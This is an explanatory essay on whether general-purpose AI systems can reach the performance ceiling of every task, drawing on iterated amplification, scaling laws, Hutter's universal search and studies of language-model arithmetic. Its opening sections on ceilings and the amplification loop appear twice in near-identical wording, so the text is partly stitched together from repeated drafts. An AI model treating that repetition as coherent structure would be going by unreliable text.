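# Can a general-purpose AI system reach the performance ceiling of every task? Diminishing returns in arithmetic, protein structure prediction and other cases

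## The question, and what a performance ceiling is

A performance ceiling is the best result that any system could achieve on a task. For multiplying two whole numbers, the ceiling is a perfect score, because there is exactly one right answer and a pocket calculator finds it every time. The ceiling is lower for a task like calling a fair coin, which nobody can do correctly more than half the time in the long run, because nothing the caller knows before the toss determines how the coin will land. Most tasks people give to artificial intelligence (AI) have a ceiling somewhere between these two, and often nobody knows exactly where.

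Engineers have used two kinds of system for such tasks. A specialised system is a program or model with knowledge of one task built into its design, such as a calculator, whose circuits implement the rules of arithmetic. A general-purpose system is a learning method or model that nobody designed for the task in question. Large language models, for example, learn by predicting text, and people then use them to translate, write programs and do sums. General-purpose systems have improved largely through more data, larger models and more computation, and each further gain has tended to require a larger increase in these than the one before it.

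One view of AI progress holds that these diminishing returns do not matter much in the end. Give a general system more resources and its answers improve. Train it to produce the improved answers directly, give the new version more resources again, and keep going. On this view the system approaches the best possible performance on any task whatever. There are at least three ways to read that claim:

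- The limit reading: with unlimited time, data and computation, a general system reaches the ceiling of every task.
- The affordable reading: a general system reaches the ceiling, or comes close enough, at a cost that somebody would pay.
- The parity reading: a general system reaches the ceiling as cheaply as a specialised system does.

Suppose a language model could multiply two twenty-digit numbers without error, but only by writing out its working for ten minutes on an expensive chip. That would support the limit reading for multiplication. It might support the affordable reading for someone who urgently needed the answer and had no other tool. It would count heavily against the parity reading, since a calculator does the same multiplication instantly at almost no cost.

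### The loop of amplification and distillation

The best-known form of the loop comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. He wanted to train AI systems on tasks too large for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a city's transport network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and reports tests on small problems.

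Two operations alternate. Amplification means getting better output from a system by giving it more resources, such as time, search, extra attempts or copies of itself. Distillation means training a model to give directly, at lower cost, the output that a slower or larger system produces. Amplification therefore spends inference compute (the computation that goes into each answer), and distillation spends training compute (the computation that goes into making the model). In Christiano's version one round goes like this:

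1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original one.
3. The model trains on the original question paired with the combined answer, until it can give such answers in a single step.
4. The person starts again with the improved copies, which can now handle harder pieces.

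At first the model answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help and learns only to copy the simple answers the person can give alone. After that, the person working with copies of the model is always a little better than one copy, and the model keeps learning to match their combined answers, which improve as it does. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

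A process that starts from one person's judgement could end up surpassing that person. In a simplified version with no training, each round of amplification only doubles the time the person has to think. If they start with one day per question, after thirteen rounds they have 8,192 days, which is more than 22 years. With one day, they would do worse than an expert in a field they had never studied, but with 22 years they could learn the field before answering. Distillation, if it worked perfectly, would put the result of all that thought into a model that replies in seconds.

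This picture depends on two assumptions. The first is that long reasoning can be divided into short pieces that copies pass to one another, without any single copy needing to keep track of the whole. The second is that training preserves most of what amplification gained. I think the first is more doubtful, because a thousand people who each spend an hour on a theorem and leave notes for the next person may never find a proof that one mathematician finds in a few years.

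## The question, and what a performance ceiling is

A performance ceiling is the best result any system could achieve on a task. For some tasks the ceiling is a perfect score. Two whole numbers have exactly one product, and a pocket calculator finds it every time. For other tasks the ceiling is lower. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, because nothing the caller knows before the toss determines how the coin will land. Most tasks people give to artificial intelligence (AI) have a ceiling somewhere between these two, and often nobody knows exactly where.

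Engineers have approached such tasks with two kinds of system. A specialised system has knowledge of one task built into its design, as a calculator has the rules of arithmetic built into its circuits. A general-purpose system is a learning method or model that nobody designed for the task in question. Large language models, for example, learn by predicting text, and people then use them to translate, write programs and do sums. General-purpose systems have improved largely through more data, larger models and more computation, and each further gain has tended to require a larger increase in these than the one before.

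One view of AI progress holds that these diminishing returns do not matter much in the end. Give a general system more resources and its answers improve. Train it to produce the improved answers directly, give the new version more resources again, and keep going. On this view the system approaches the best possible performance on any task whatever. There are at least three ways to read that claim:

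- The limit reading: with unlimited time, data and computation, a general system reaches the ceiling of every task.
- The affordable reading: a general system reaches the ceiling, or comes close enough, at a cost that somebody would pay.
- The parity reading: a general system reaches the ceiling as cheaply as a specialised system does.

Suppose a language model could multiply two twenty-digit numbers without error, but needed ten minutes of written working on an expensive chip. This would support the limit reading for multiplication, and might support the affordable reading for someone with an urgent need and no other tool. It would count heavily against the parity reading, because a calculator gives the same answer instantly at almost no cost.

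### The loop of amplification and distillation

The best-known form of the loop comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. He wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too large for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a city's transport network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the method and tests it on small problems.

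Two operations alternate. Amplification means getting better output from a system by giving it more resources, such as time, search, extra attempts or copies of itself. Distillation means training a model to give directly, at lower cost, the output that a slower or larger system produces. Amplification spends inference compute (the computation that goes into each answer), and distillation spends training compute (the computation that goes into making the model). In Christiano's version one round goes like this:

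1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original one.
3. The model trains on the original question paired with the combined answer, until it can give such answers in a single step.
4. The person starts again with the improved copies, which can now handle harder pieces.

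At first the model answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help and learns only to copy the simple answers the person can give alone. After that, if all goes well, the person working with copies of the model stays a little ahead of a single copy, and the model keeps learning to match their improving answers.

A process that starts from one person's judgement could end up surpassing that person. In a simplified version without the training, each round of amplification only doubles the time the person has to think. They start with one day per question, have two days after one round, and have 8,192 days, or more than 22 years, after thirteen rounds. In a field they had never studied, they would lose to an expert if they had only a day, but 22 years would give them time to learn the field before answering. If distillation worked perfectly, it would produce a model that gives the result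 of all that thought in seconds.

This picture assumes that long reasoning can be divided into short pieces that copies pass to one another, without any single copy holding the whole in mind. It also assumes that training preserves most of what amplification gained. Neither assumption is obviously true. In the case of the first, a thousand people who each spend an hour on a theorem and leave notes for the next may never find a proof that one mathematician finds in a few years.

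The loop improves the model only if the amplified output is better than the model's own. Christiano and colleagues argue that this condition is easy to meet. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model has something better than itself to imitate. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that can be split among copies working at the same time.

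The loop also needs some way to keep errors out, and the experiments illustrate how this can work. One of the five test problems was to find where a given item ends up after *k* repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The position after 2*k* repetitions can be found in two steps, by finding where the item goes after *k*, then where the item in that new position goes after another *k*. A short hand-written program split the questions in place of the person. The model never saw correct answers to the hard questions. Only the most basic question, where an item goes after a single shuffle, always got a correct answer. The model still learned all five problems almost as fast as a comparison model that trained on correct answers throughout, though it used about twice the computation per question.

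Accuracy did fall slightly from level to level, because one right answer at a given depth requires several right answers at the depth below. As a made-up example, if the model is right 99% of the time at one level, and each answer at the next level up depends on two of those answers, it will be right about 98% of the time there. Six levels up, if no errors are corrected along the way, it will be right about 53% of the time. Christiano and colleagues limited this problem in two ways. They moved on to larger problems only once the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly, and their program returned a question mark whenever the smaller answers contradicted one another. Both are easy to do for shuffles. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real tasks in the same way.

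A checker of this kind is a verifier, which may be a program, a proof checker, a suite of tests, a vote among several attempts or another model. Games have an excellent verifier. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) pointed to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as a loop that already worked, and a commenter on the post observed that somebody eventually wins each game, which keeps the learned policy from drifting away from reality. In its account of iterated amplification, OpenAI drew the same contrast between the AlphaGo Zero method, which strengthens an existing training signal, and Christiano's scheme, which has to build one from the answers to easier questions.

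Christiano's post also says that such a loop converges towards a fixed point, where amplification no longer changes the model's answers. Performance at that point may still be below the task's ceiling. If all the copies share a mistaken belief that nothing in the procedure can expose, further rounds will not correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the proposal, doubted in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that any concrete and consistent version of the whole scheme would work. He was assessing it as a route to safe AI, which requires more than high scores, but the missing specification matters for performance too, because more resources improve an answer only under a definite procedure for using them.

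### Two kinds of ceiling, two kinds of error

The task ceiling is the best performance any system could reach on a task given the information supplied with it. For example, someone who must guess a person's height from their age alone has a lower ceiling than someone who also has a photograph, and no amount of thinking closes that gap.

The measured ceiling is the best score that a particular test can register. It can differ from the score that perfect performance would earn, because the ground truth, meaning the answers against which the test scores predictions, may contain errors. If the answer key to a 100-question test contains three mistakes, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97. A less accurate system that makes the same three mistakes and answers the rest correctly scores 100. Some ground truth is exact, like a product in arithmetic, but ground truth that comes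 from measurement, like the shape of a protein, carries the errors of the instrument.

Irreducible error, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is the error that even the best possible predictor makes because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Reducible error is the rest, which better models, more data or more compute can remove. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to call heads on every toss, which fails on 30% of them. A player who calls heads at random 70% of the time fails on 42%. Of that player's errors, 30 percentage points are irreducible and 12 are reducible. Anyone can calculate the Bayes error for a coin of known bias, but nobody has a formula for photographs, speech or English prose, so researchers have to estimate it from how systems improve.

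### The three regions of a learning curve

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first broad studies of that improvement. The researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the same data, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. The paper plots error against the number of training examples and divides the resulting learning curve into three regions.

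In the small-data region, the model has too few examples to do better than guessing. The image classifiers tested were wrong about 99.9% of the time when trained on fewer than about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 kinds of object, as blind guessing would be. Next is the power-law region, where multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. Last is the irreducible-error region, where the curve flattens at a floor set by the Bayes error and by defects such as wrongly labelled examples.

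The slope in the power-law region determines how much more data it takes to reduce error. If error is proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −*b*, halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many examples. The exponents below come from Hestness and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
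| Image classification | wrong first guesses | −0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation | wrong word pieces | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | about 39,000 times |

These multiples assume that the trend continues all the way down, but it must flatten at some point as the error nears its floor. Earlier theory had led researchers to expect exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data. Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. A better design therefore reduces the data needed to reach a given error, but each further halving still takes the same multiple of data.

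None of their real applications had reached the irreducible region, and they confirmed the floor only in toy problems. Many curves did go flat, but because the models were too small to keep improving with more data. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million improved until about 860 hours. Someone who tested only the smaller model might have mistaken its limit for the limit of the task.

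In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) tested a case where the lowest possible error was known to be zero. He trained one image classifier, had it label a separate set of pictures, and trained further classifiers of various sizes on those labels. The labels contained no noise, and the larger classifiers could in principle have reproduced the first one exactly. Their error still levelled off above zero. Rosenfeld concluded that the main sources of error in deep learning keep it very far from the lower limit. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a task ceiling until somebody has tried a larger or different system.

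### A formula for diminishing returns

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates error to compute, data or model size. In its simplest form, with compute as the resource:

error = E + k·C^(−a)

C is the compute, E is the irreducible error, and the second term is the reducible error, which shrinks as C grows. The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a sets how fast the reducible error shrinks. Researchers have fitted values of E for text, but the numbers here are invented. In this example, E is 1.7, the reducible error at today's compute is 0.5, and a is 0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which leaves about 0.35. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times the compute.

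| Compute, relative to today | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 1.76 |

The same numbers can look like steady progress or stagnation, depending on how they are plotted. When both axes are logarithmic, so that each step along an axis multiplies by ten, the reducible error falls in a straight line with no sign of slowing. On ordinary axes, with compute running from 1 to 10,000, the total error drops by 0.25 within the first hundredth of the horizontal axis and by only about half as much over the rest, where the curve looks nearly flat. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* criticizes the well-known charts in OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper as deceptive because their logarithmic axes make inaccuracy seem to fall with no diminishing returns.

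The phrase "diminishing returns" needs care for the same reason. Returns diminish at every point of a power law, including the stretches where the field made its most celebrated progress. The blog note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* suggests that people who announce diminishing returns mean results worse than the known law predicts. Such results would be news, because the law already predicts that each further improvement will be more expensive.

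E is harder to estimate than the formula suggests, because curves with and without a floor look almost the same near the start and diverge only where experiments are most expensive. Suppose an analyst assumes there is no floor and fits a pure power law to the first two rows of the table. The fit predicts an error of 1.67 at 10,000 times the compute, which is below the true floor of 1.7. The actual error would be 1.83.

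A fitted E also holds only for a fixed family of designs, source of data and training recipe, because the fitted constants absorb all three, as Bryant and Liu (2026) stress in *Practical Scaling Laws*. They extend the most widely used formula, Chinchilla (named after a DeepMind language model), which has separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training examples. Their version adds an upper bound on the loss, equal to that of a model that has learned nothing, and a penalty for models too large for the available data. With a limited stock of distinct examples, the curve then levels off above E, and beyond a certain size a larger model does worse even with infinite compute. In 16 of 18 tests on held-out training runs, this version predicted the results better than any rival formula. The limit reading therefore requires data to grow along with compute.

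### What theory can settle

One theorem seems at first to prove the whole claim. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) constructs a single program that solves any well-defined problem as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, up to a factor of 5 and some additive terms. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that Hutter calls a problem well-defined if a formal proof can establish that a solution is correct and that its running time has a bound a computer can work out quickly.

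The program receives a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow method that gets the right answer, and runs three processes in parallel. The first uses 10% of the computing time to list all mathematical proofs in order of length and look for any that shows some other program to be equivalent to the specification and to finish within a stated time. The second uses another 10% to calculate those time limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit. Hutter's example is multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and faster known methods take about *n*^2.81. If a method that takes about *n*² log *n* steps exists, along with such a proof for it, Hutter's program will find it and, on large enough matrices, run at most about five times slower than that method.

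The difficulty is in the additive terms. Hutter's bound on the running time is

5·t(x) + d·(time to compute t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the time limit of the best provable program on input x. The constant c covers the search through proofs, and it grows in proportion to 2 raised to the length of the proof in bits. A proof only 1,000 bits long, about as much as a line or two of text, already gives a c above 10^302 steps. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would have completed fewer than 10^36 since the beginning of the universe. Hutter acknowledges that the constants are tremendous and that they spoil the program's practical use.

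The limit reading is therefore true for well-defined problems, and the theorem also supports a form of the parity reading when the inputs are so large that c no longer matters. It has no bearing on what is practical to compute. The program is general, but it works by searching for a specialised method and running that. Hutter says the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which include most of what people want from machine learning. For example, nobody can write a formal specification of "the correct transcript of this recording" for a proof to work from.

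People who doubt that one system could be best at everything often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that each of the eight possible strings of three binary digits has a label, 0 or 1. There are 256 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of seven strings and must predict the eighth. Whatever the seven labels are, exactly two of the 256 labellings agree with them, one with a 0 for the eighth string and one with a 1. Averaged over both, every method of prediction is right half the time, whether it is a neural network or a coin toss.

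The argument is sound, but the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and when there are many more than eight strings, nearly all labellings are patternless. If every labelling were equally likely in practice, the task ceiling for the unseen string would also be half, and even the crudest learner would already have reached it. But photographs, proteins and sentences have regularities, some of them common to many tasks. A method that exploits these can beat its rivals on all the problems anyone cares about while losing on an immense number of patternless ones that nobody will ever pose. We have to measure how much structure real tasks share and how hard it is for a general system to learn it.

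## Arithmetic: exact answers and compounding errors

Arithmetic has no irreducible error, so its task ceiling is 100% accuracy. A pocket calculator reaches this ceiling for any numbers that fit on its display, and a short computer program reaches it for numbers thousands of digits long, both with negligible computing power. A general-purpose network can only catch up with them, by making fewer errors on longer numbers and perhaps by managing without an outside tool.

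Arithmetic is a good test of a language model because the correct answers contain no noise. If a network gets a product wrong, the error comes from the network or its training.

### One product by hand

The school method for multiplying 62 × 79 finds two partial products, 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, and adds them to get 4,898. Working column by column from the right gives the same answer and makes it easier to see what each digit depends on.

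| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Column total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×9 = 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 6×9 + 2×7 = 68 | 1 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 6×7 = 42 | 6 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In general, number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The total for column k is

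t(k) = (sum of all aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1)

The digit to write is the remainder when t(k) is divided by 10, and the carry is t(k)/10 rounded down. Earlier columns affect later ones only through the column total.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. The units digit of the answer depends on only one of these. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten, four in its own column and six that affect it only through carries. The leading digit depends on all 16 in principle, but the rough size of the two numbers usually determines it. The middle digits are therefore the hardest.

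A single error in any step makes the final answer wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B works out 62 × 79 in writing. It gets both partial products right but adds them incorrectly, getting 4,858 instead of 4,898.

### Why questions and answers alone are not enough

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes and generates text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The network does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the next digit is to compute. If it gives an answer without intermediate steps, all the multiplying and carrying behind a digit must fit into a single pass through the layers.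 Writing out the steps spreads the calculation over many passes and lets the network use its earlier results.

Direct answers can become less accurate very quickly as numbers grow. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on 100 plain questions of each size. It got 99% of multiplication questions right with one-digit numbers, 82% with two digits, 43% with three, 13% with four and 5% with five. Its accuracy on addition never fell below 99%.

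Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the cause in networks small enough to analyze in detail. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, showing it only the question and the answer. It got about 81% of the digits right, which left an average of one or two errors in each eight-digit answer, and only about 1% of the answers were entirely correct. Neither longer training nor a 12-layer network helped.

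This network produced its answers starting with the units digit. It learned the first two digits and the last one almost immediately, and the third later, but never the remaining four. Those four were then the only digits still producing errors, yet the errors stopped falling. Training makes small adjustments, each of which should reduce the error a little. A middle digit requires many products and the right carry all at once, and apparently no small adjustment brought the network closer to that. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a state that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

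Making a model larger may help more than the results from these small networks suggest. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, which is still much less reliable than a calculator.

### What a successful network computes

Bai and colleagues trained a second network of the same size on examples that at first all included full written working, usually called a chain of thought. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of the working, starting from the left, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working.

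Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, even though ordinary training failed to find a solution.

The first layer of the successful network uses attention to pick out pairs of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. Before the network writes a digit, the second layer retrieves the stored products needed to calculate it. For the hundreds digit, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with the products that determine the carry. Bai and colleagues also used a simple linear formula to estimate the column total t(k) from each network's internal state. The estimates were far more accurate for the successful network than for the failed one.

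They then went back to training on questions and answers alone, but added a small extra output to the network. As the network wrote each digit, this output had to predict the column total, which the paper calls a running sum. For 62 × 79 the targets would be 18, 69, 48 and 4. Training penalised errors in these predictions as well as in the answer. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99%.

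The network is general-purpose, but its extra signal came from somebody who already knew how to multiply and chose the column total as the thing to predict. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this fix is specific to multiplication. Their other method also requires correct working for every training example. Neither method could be used for a task whose useful intermediate steps nobody knows.

### Spaces between the digits

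A less specific change can also make a large difference. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, again without written working. When the digits ran together, it got 1% of products exactly right. When there was a space between digits, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

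A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit must also work out the next, whereas a space has no digit to represent. Satariyan and colleagues think this is a plausible reason for the improvement. As this explanation would suggest, they found that the network represents the incoming carry at the space before each digit, as an angle on a ring.

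To test whether the network uses this angle, the researchers copied the internal state at that space from one product into another. The two products in each pair had the same sum of digit products in the column but different carries. In one middle column, the digit changed to fit the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. The effect was weaker in some other columns because the network first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position.

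The explanation isn't certain. Spaces also give the network more positions, and so more calculation per answer, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of a free position. The version without spaces was trained only once, though Bai and colleagues had seen the same failure. The result at least shows that training on questions and answers can bring a network most of the way to exact answers if the format is right.

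The remaining wrong digits were almost always off by one, and mostly in the middle of the answer. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. The network also arranges the digits themselves on a circle in order of value, so a slightly wrong angle would have the same effect.

Not all ready-made language models fail this way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest of them three digits by four. Errors of one unit dominated only in the highest columns. In the tens column, 92.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits differed from the right one by an even number, against about 44% expected by chance. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than its value. Similar-sized models from Google and Meta did not show this pattern.

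Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which is close enough for an estimate but not when the answer must be exact. A model from the same series with less than half as many parameters got slightly more products right (60.8% against 56.4%). *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that larger models in the older Qwen2.5 series could multiply without error over a wider range of numbers but lost more accuracy when a problem involved a carry.

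### Learning the procedure from its steps

A person who has learned long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough paper. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained neural-network agents that come much closer to this. Each agent works on a grid, like a person using squared paper. It reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell.

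The researchers wrote a conventional program for each task and recorded what it read and wrote and how it moved. The agent learned to predict the next action in these records. For multiplication, it trained on 10,000 records with numbers of up to five digits. It then multiplied 180-digit numbers, which takes about half a million actions, and the researchers found no errors. For addition, training on 225 records with numbers of up to three digits was enough for the agent to add numbers of 2,450 digits. Both tests stopped at these lengths because the graphics processor ran out of memory.

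This is a very different result from 89% on four-digit numbers. The same rule determines the right action in a cell whether the numbers are short or long, so an agent that has learned it exactly can stay accurate as the numbers get longer. However, tests that find no errors don't prove there are none, and no general procedure can decide whether two such agents always behave alike. Random tests can also miss errors. The Neural GPU, an earlier network, could add and multiply random 2,000-digit binary numbers, yet failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits. Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested numbers made of one repeated digit, which they had found to be the hardest cases.

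Their agents could in principle learn any computable procedure, but they had a lot of help learning this one. The records came from a program that already multiplied perfectly, and the researchers matched the size of each agent's memory to the number of internal states in that program. In terms of the amplification loop, this is distillation from a specialised system. The experiment shows that gradual training can produce a procedure with no known errors, a result the other experiments did not achieve, but it does not show that a general learner would discover the procedure alone.

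The choice of steps also matters. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained small transformers to write out their working. Twenty times as much training brought accuracy on addition and subtraction to 100%, but raised it on multiplication only from 0% to 8%. The models got the digit products right but then had to add as many as nine numbers in one step. Accuracy on division by a single digit rose from 4% to 86.7% when Kasliwal rewrote the working as digit-by-digit long division and taught the skills in stages. Accuracy was zero on four-digit numbers, which the training had not included.

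A model can learn to multiply even if only some of its training examples include written steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only a tenth or a quarter of the examples included them, and further training on the model's own attempts still raised multiplication accuracy from near zero to 100%.

### Frontier models with and without tools

The largest commercial models have improved greatly since GPT-4. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, without writing out steps, GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit products right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, although selection effects may have distorted these figures.

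Models still need written reasoning for longer numbers. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiplying numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 got 14.2% exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tools, so they treat commercial models' scores as upper bounds.

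Addition shows more clearly how a tool affects accuracy. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes a test in which models added pairs of random numbers from 1 to 100 digits long, with 100 problems at each length. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell well short of 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Mishandled carries and misaligned digits explained more than half of every model's mistakes. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided this decline, usually by writing a short Python program to compute the sum.

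### How errors compound

As in the shuffle experiments, small error rates compound over a long calculation. Suppose a network gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which half of all chains succeed, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. When errors are rare, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the chain about ten times as long.

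Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2n² steps. The last column of the table uses this count.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which half of chains succeed | Steps at which 99% succeed | Digits per factor at which half of products are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | about 6 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | about 19 |
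| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | about 59 |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets a network handle numbers only about three times as long, because the number of steps grows with the square of the length. Calculator-like reliability is also much harder to reach than 50% reliability. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a network completes 693-step chains correctly half the time, but it can manage only ten steps if 99% of its chains must be correct.

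Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that short tests understate progress. A gain from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a single-step test, but it lets a model complete a chain of steps ten times as long. This is true, but it doesn't eliminate diminishing returns to compute. If the error rate per step followed the same power law as the invented scaling example earlier, doubling the length of the chain would still take about 100 times the compute. Nobody has established such a law for these step errors. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted for many more steps, with no sign of levelling off, but they tested at most four sizes from any one model family and chose not to fit a formula.

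In the main experiment, a model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It needs no outside knowledge and no plan, so the test measures only whether it can keep carrying out simple instructions. Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per step, it would take 69 turns for half the runs to fail. For half to fail by turn 15, accuracy per step must average about 95.5% or less.

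Accuracy may have fallen as the task went on because the text grew longer, because it contained the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, though models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse every model did, including the largest. One error therefore makes the next more likely. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

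Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why.

Reasoning also let models add many more numbers in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each reasoning model could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Those rates are very low, but a calculator would still be far more reliable.

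The formula can also underestimate accuracy, because it assumes that no errors are corrected, and arithmetic has quick checks. One of the oldest is casting out nines, which adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains. For 62 × 79 this gives 8 and 7, whose product, 56, reduces to 2. The correct answer, 4,898, also reduces to 2, but Qwen3-8B's answer, 4,858, reduces to 7, so it must be wrong. The check misses any error that is a multiple of nine, but it always catches a single digit that is one too high or too low, the most common error in the network that Satariyan and colleagues trained.

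A network can also make mistakes in such checks. When Sinha and colleagues prompted models to recheck their running total at every turn, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking. Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped another model only slightly. Showing that model only the most recent turns helped much more, but this works only for tasks where the older turns no longer matter.

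### What one product costs

Kreitner and colleagues found that reasoning models write between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Long multiplication of two 15-digit numbers takes about 450 steps. On these rough assumptions, the model does more than four trillion times as much work as long multiplication requires. If it wrote only the 30 digits of the answer, it would still do about 13 billion times as much.

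The parity reading therefore fails badly for arithmetic. The affordable reading does better, because even 30,000 tokens are cheap enough that somebody who needed the answer would pay for them. GPT-5.5's direct answers suggest that better training could narrow the gap. Kreitner and colleagues tried changing how a network represents numbers. They encoded each number as a single token in the binary format used by computer hardware, and small language models then learned to multiply and divide almost perfectly. This method also builds knowledge of the task into a general system.

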